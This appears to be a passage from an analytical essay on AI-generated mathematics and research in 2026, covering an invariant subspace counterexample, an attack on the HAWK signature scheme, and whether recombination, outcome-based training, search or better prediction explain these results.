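In December, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a set of points, such as a line or plane through the origin, that all stay in the set when an operation is applied. The line through an eigenvector is an example. Every square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, the origin alone and the whole space.

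Hilbert spaces extend this geometry to infinitely many dimensions, where an operation may have no eigenvectors. For example, shifting a list one place to the right, so that (a, b, c, …) becomes (0, a, b, …), has none. But the lists that begin with 0 still form an invariant subspace, because shifting one of them gives another list that begins with 0. The question was whether every bounded linear operation on such a space has a closed, nontrivial invariant subspace, and Claude constructed an operation that has none.

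People had already built such operations on some Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces in which angles need not be defined. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) credits the construction to an internal Claude model and reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself ran the Lean proof through three separate checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces.

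AlphaEvolve's method would be hard to apply to the invariant subspace problem. A program can quickly score a way of multiplying matrices, but no finite set of tests can show that an operator has no invariant subspace. That requires a proof covering infinitely many candidate subspaces.

HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key that once took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would now take about 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

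Anthropic's cryptography work cost about $100,000 in tokens. According to Willison (2026), one prompt included the line "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that a person had been rejecting easy findings. That is selection by outcome, but it gave the model only a type of result to look for, not a method for finding one.

The explicit search systems and the 2026 results therefore differ a good deal in where results decided what to keep:

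| Case | Scale | Where results decided what to keep |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Up to several days per problem | At every step, with Lean and the network's estimates |
| AlphaEvolve | Many rounds of changes | At every new program, with a score |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | In the choice of problem, the merging of findings and probably the agents' reasoning |
| Typical October result | One agent, equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Probably in the agent's reasoning, then in the choice of what to publish |
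| HAWK | One model and one researcher for 60 hours | In the researcher's requests and probably the model's reasoning |

### How new the ideas are

In early 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Around the middle of the year, the research group Epoch AI similarly wrote in *About FrontierMath* that even the most impressive contributions by AI had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory from nothing would be a significant further step.

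The zeta function proof mostly combines existing ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Leech and colleagues note that the paper with the proof also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

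The result needed only existing concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would take new ones. This weakens any argument that a system can't get far because it only recombines what people know.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer also reports finding one of his favorite methods in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The method replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, and mentions the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that's true, reusing tricks in unexpected places is a large part of what human mathematicians do as well.

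The best evidence that a model produced an original idea comes from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for much of her career. She writes that the model "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction, and that it is neither of the two codes she would have recognized. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. She sent the messages on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, so she may still find that the code rests on a familiar idea.

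Other results depart from the experts' plans. The version of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because nobody could find the right kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof does not use such a formula, though it depends on two other new results from the same release.

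Aaronson also lists a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The model's answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. A model that imitated the majority would have given the expected answer, so something else must have guided this one, most likely the mathematics itself.

Byrnes's claim was reasonable when he made it, but it is harder to defend now. Models have invented at least one object that surprised a specialist, and "applying known techniques" has produced results that specialists thought were out of reach. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because none of these examples is a new theory that reorganizes a subject. A construction becomes a useful frame when other people use it to solve other problems, and nobody could know within weeks whether that will happen. Very few papers by people contain such a frame, so it would be unfair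 to demand one from every proof.

### The explanations that remain

Copying known solutions cannot explain these results. An obscure earlier proof might exist for one or two of the 372 problems, but not for problems that whole research communities were working on. The remaining explanations are recombining human methods, training on outcomes, and sampling many attempts and checking them. Each result probably involves more than one of these.

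Sampling huge numbers of guesses and checking them with a verifier explains AlphaEvolve's results well, but it explains the typical October result poorly, because one agent with one prompt usually produced the proof. It may matter more for Navier–Stokes, though the agents there built on each other's findings. So the strongest form of the idea that models succeed this way doesn't fit most of these results. If the model searched, it mostly did so in its own reasoning, and it must have been fairly good at judging which ideas were promising.

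Training on outcomes could have taught the model to judge which methods go together. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they used reinforcement learning for the model behind their 2025 olympiad result, and that letting it think for much longer brought surprising gains. Studies of small models found that rewards can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately, and a proof that makes two methods compatible looks like the same ability on a much larger scale. But OpenAI's accounts of the 2026 results don't separate the effects of this training from those of pretraining, and a bigger base model might also have been better at choosing which methods to combine.

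Recombination is compatible with the other two explanations, because it describes what a proof is made of, while training and sampling describe how the model found the right combination. Thousands of techniques are known. If a field had just 1,000 and a proof needed six of them in the right order, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible sequences, far more than 10,000 agents could write out. Human text may therefore have supplied every part of the proof, but something still had to guide the model to the combination that works.

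These results don't settle Byrnes's argument about continual learning either. The models' training data included almost all of the relevant mathematics, so they never had to build a subject from concepts missing from that data, which is what his linear algebra test requires.

### Research without an answer to check

A mathematician can tell whether a proof works, even if it takes months. Most research has no such test, and the models do less well at it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a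 data center.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, as one would expect from a model that imitates well but searches little. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that poor judgment of results limits their search. A model that overrates its first draft is less likely to try another. The same model might search persistently for a proof, where an error can show up as a contradiction, but stop early on a report, where errors can more easily go unnoticed.

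Outcome-based training could also explain the difference, because it gives models far more practice at judging their progress in mathematics and programming than at judging whether a finding is interesting. But the sample is small, with six models tested on one organization's tasks, and some of the models' weaknesses may come from a lack of information about what Epoch AI wanted.

### How much better prediction could explain

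In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain found from OpenAI's losses that prediction itself improved much faster over the same period. Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should instead slow down unless the methods improve, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

A small reduction in loss can have a large effect on a long text. If the average loss falls by Δ per token, the probability of a particular text of N tokens rises by a factor of

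$$e^{N\Delta}$$

If the loss on a 5,000-token proof falls by 0.01 per token, the proof becomes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times more likely. That is a gain of 72 bits, compared with about 5 bits from outcome-based training in Byrnes's invented example. Better prediction could therefore account for much of the recent progress, and ordinary sampling might now produce a proof that last year's base model would practically never have written.

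As with Byrnes's figures, though, most of those bits might go to notation and phrasing rather than to the few tokens that carry the idea. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, which is weak evidence of how well its models predict mathematics. Reinforcement learning and the amount of computation spent on each problem changed over the same period, so the timing doesn't show that prediction is the cause.

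Imitation and search may also improve each other. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring a great many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. Models would then search for better ways to train predictors and test each idea by whether it lowers the loss. The resulting base model would still learn by imitating human text, but part of its skill would come from other models' search.
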